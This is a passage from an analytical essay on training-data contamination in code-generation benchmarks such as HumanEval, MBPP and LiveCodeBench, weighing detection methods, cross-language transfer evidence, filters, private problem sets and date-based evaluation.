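| Riddell and colleagues' program comparison | 76% | 57% |
| Yang and colleagues' language-model judge | 100% | 17% |

The comparison favours TRACER because nearly half of the related pairs in the test set (128 of 265) share only logic, while Yang and colleagues built their judge to find reworded versions of the same problem. The judge produced no false positives, and many of the pairs it missed are ones its developers might not call contamination.

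Removing trivial tasks matters even more for benchmarks like these, because TRACER would presumably discard much of HumanEval and MBPP, along with its own example of finding the largest number. This makes sense when looking for leaks, since such code is everywhere. But an evaluator who wants to know how many problems are new to a model has to count the trivial ones too. A contamination rate from TRACER and the 100% for MBPP therefore measure different things.

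### What scores in other languages can show

Cassano and colleagues considered whether training on the solutions had inflated Codex's Python score on HumanEval. Their translations of the benchmark into other languages were new in 2022, so Codex could not have seen them, yet it did as well in JavaScript and several other languages as in Python. They concluded that any overlap between HumanEval and the training data had a negligible effect.

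This is a good argument against one form of memorisation. If Codex could only reproduce Python text, overlap would have raised its Python score and left the others unchanged. But a model that has learned from a Python program how to solve a problem may be able to write the same steps in JavaScript. Overlap would then raise both scores, so equal scores would not rule it out.

To test such transfer directly, Yang and colleagues translated the HumanEval solutions into other languages, trained CodeLlama on the translations, and evaluated it on the Python originals.

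| Additional training | CodeLlama 7B | CodeLlama 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 36.0% |
| Solutions in C | 45.7% | 48.2% |
| Solutions in C, JavaScript, Rust, Go and Java | 59.8% | 67.1% |
| Reworded solutions in Python | 67.7% | 81.1% |

Training on solutions in C alone raised Python scores by more than 12 points, and training on solutions in five languages raised them by 27 and 31. Some of the gain may come from training on short functions in general, since Yang and colleagues report no comparison with unrelated programs. The transfer is also from other languages to Python, whereas the argument about Codex concerns transfer from Python to other languages. The size of the effect could differ, but there is no obvious reason why transfer should work in only one direction.

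Codex's results on MBPP also weaken the argument, because it did significantly better in Python than in any other language. If a tie on HumanEval is evidence against an effect of overlap, this gap should count as evidence for one, and Cassano and colleagues do not discuss it. The gap has other possible causes. For instance, the translated MBPP prompts contain no examples, and removing the examples from HumanEval lowered Codex's scores in several languages.

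So the tie makes it unlikely that Codex's Python score came mainly from copied text, but it doesn't show that overlap had a negligible effect. This reasoning doesn't apply to later models, because the translations have been public since 2022. Evol-instruct also contains a HumanEval problem as the beginning of a C++ program.

*Multi-LCB* offers some evidence from newer models. Its ten best models had a higher average score over all 12 languages on older contest problems, and the score fell in steps around the dates when the models' training data ended. Python is only one of the 12, so it probably does not account for the whole drop. The drop is consistent with solutions transferring between languages, but people also publish contest solutions in many languages, so the models may have seen them directly. The paper claims that contamination differs between languages, which an average over all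 of them cannot show.

### Filters and rewritten problems

A developer can use a language model to filter benchmark problems out of training data, as Yang and colleagues proposed in 2023. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on NVIDIA's models, describes such a filter in use. The filter removed competition mathematics problems that had been translated into Chinese and changed to ask for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator instead of the fraction. A filter that only matches text would have missed them. The language model checks only the pairs of problems that an earlier search selects, so some duplicates remain. Unless the training data is public, outsiders also have to trust that the developer used the filter well.

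Evaluators can change benchmark problems, though they cannot remove the originals from a model's training data. *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?* (2025) proposes altering the programs automatically. A model that has memorised a text word for word should do worse when the text changes. In one example from CRUXEval, which tests whether models can predict what a program does, one model's answer changed when a variable was renamed, while DeepSeek V3 handled both versions.

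If a model's training data contains a benchmark problem, rewriting the problem still leaves a semantic duplicate in that data. CodeLlama's rise to 81.1% shows that training on one wording can greatly improve results on another, so a stable score after rewriting is weak evidence that a model had not seen the problem. A drop in score is also ambiguous, because the new version may be less clear, as in Akli and colleagues' experiment with vaguer names.

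Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting scores on a related benchmark as a control, because a gain on the main benchmark alone would suggest contamination. In their own results, however, training on MBPP duplicates also raised the HumanEval score, so an evaluator using HumanEval as the control would have mistaken the gain for a general improvement.

### Private problems

Unpublished problems cannot end up in training data collected from the web. But other researchers can't inspect them or see where a model failed, so Matton and colleagues object that everyone has to trust the quality of the hidden tests. HumanEval's history supports this objection, since Liu and colleagues could find 18 defective reference solutions because the files were public.

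A private set also stays private only if the evaluator runs the model on their own computers. Testing a closed model means sending the prompts to its developer. An agreement not to store them can help, but the evaluator usually cannot verify that the developer follows it.

For these reasons Matton and colleagues published LBPP, knowing that later models would probably train on it. They expected it to be useful for a while because developers release new models so quickly. A new benchmark is therefore useful only for a limited time, and someone has to keep paying for replacements. Experienced programmers wrote LBPP, and reviewers rejected about a third of their suggestions.

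### Problems newer than the model

LiveCodeBench reduces the work of writing new problems by collecting those that contest sites publish anyway. The version that Jain and colleagues describe has 612 problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, published between May 2023 and August 2024, with more than 18 tests each on average. Every problem has a date, so an evaluator can use only those published after a model's training data ends. If the developer has not disclosed when the training data ends, the evaluator uses the model's release date.

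Researchers can also use the dates to look for contamination. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September, its release month according to the paper. GPT-4o's score fell after its own training data ended in late 2023. Each two-month period has only about 40 LeetCode problems, so a single score is uncertain by about eight points, but DeepSeek's drop is far larger than that. The two models' scores fell at different times, each near the model's own cut-off. If LeetCode's problems had become harder, both scores should have fallen at the same time, so the difference is strong evidence that the models had seen the older problems or solutions to them.

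The effect did not appear on every site or in every model. Scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly steady, perhaps because the training data contained fewer solutions to them. GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large showed no clear drop on either site. A problem's age therefore does not prove that a model has seen it or benefited from having seen it.

As of 2026, the method's main weakness is that its problems age. *Multi-LCB* was published in June 2026, but its newest problems date from May 2025. They were new to the models in that study, but the training data of a model trained in 2026 could include all of them. An evaluator has to add recent problems before each comparison, as Kadam did in October 2026. Using only problems from the latest months also leaves fewer of them, which increases random error. Petryshyn and Lukoševičius preferred recent OpenAPI files, but these are all public, so later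 models could also have been trained on them.

A recently published problem is not necessarily new either. Contest authors reuse ideas, and Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data for about three-quarters of the Codeforces problems they checked. Easier problems were more likely to have duplicates. A model may therefore have already trained on an older equivalent of a new problem, and filtering benchmark problems by date would not exclude such cases.
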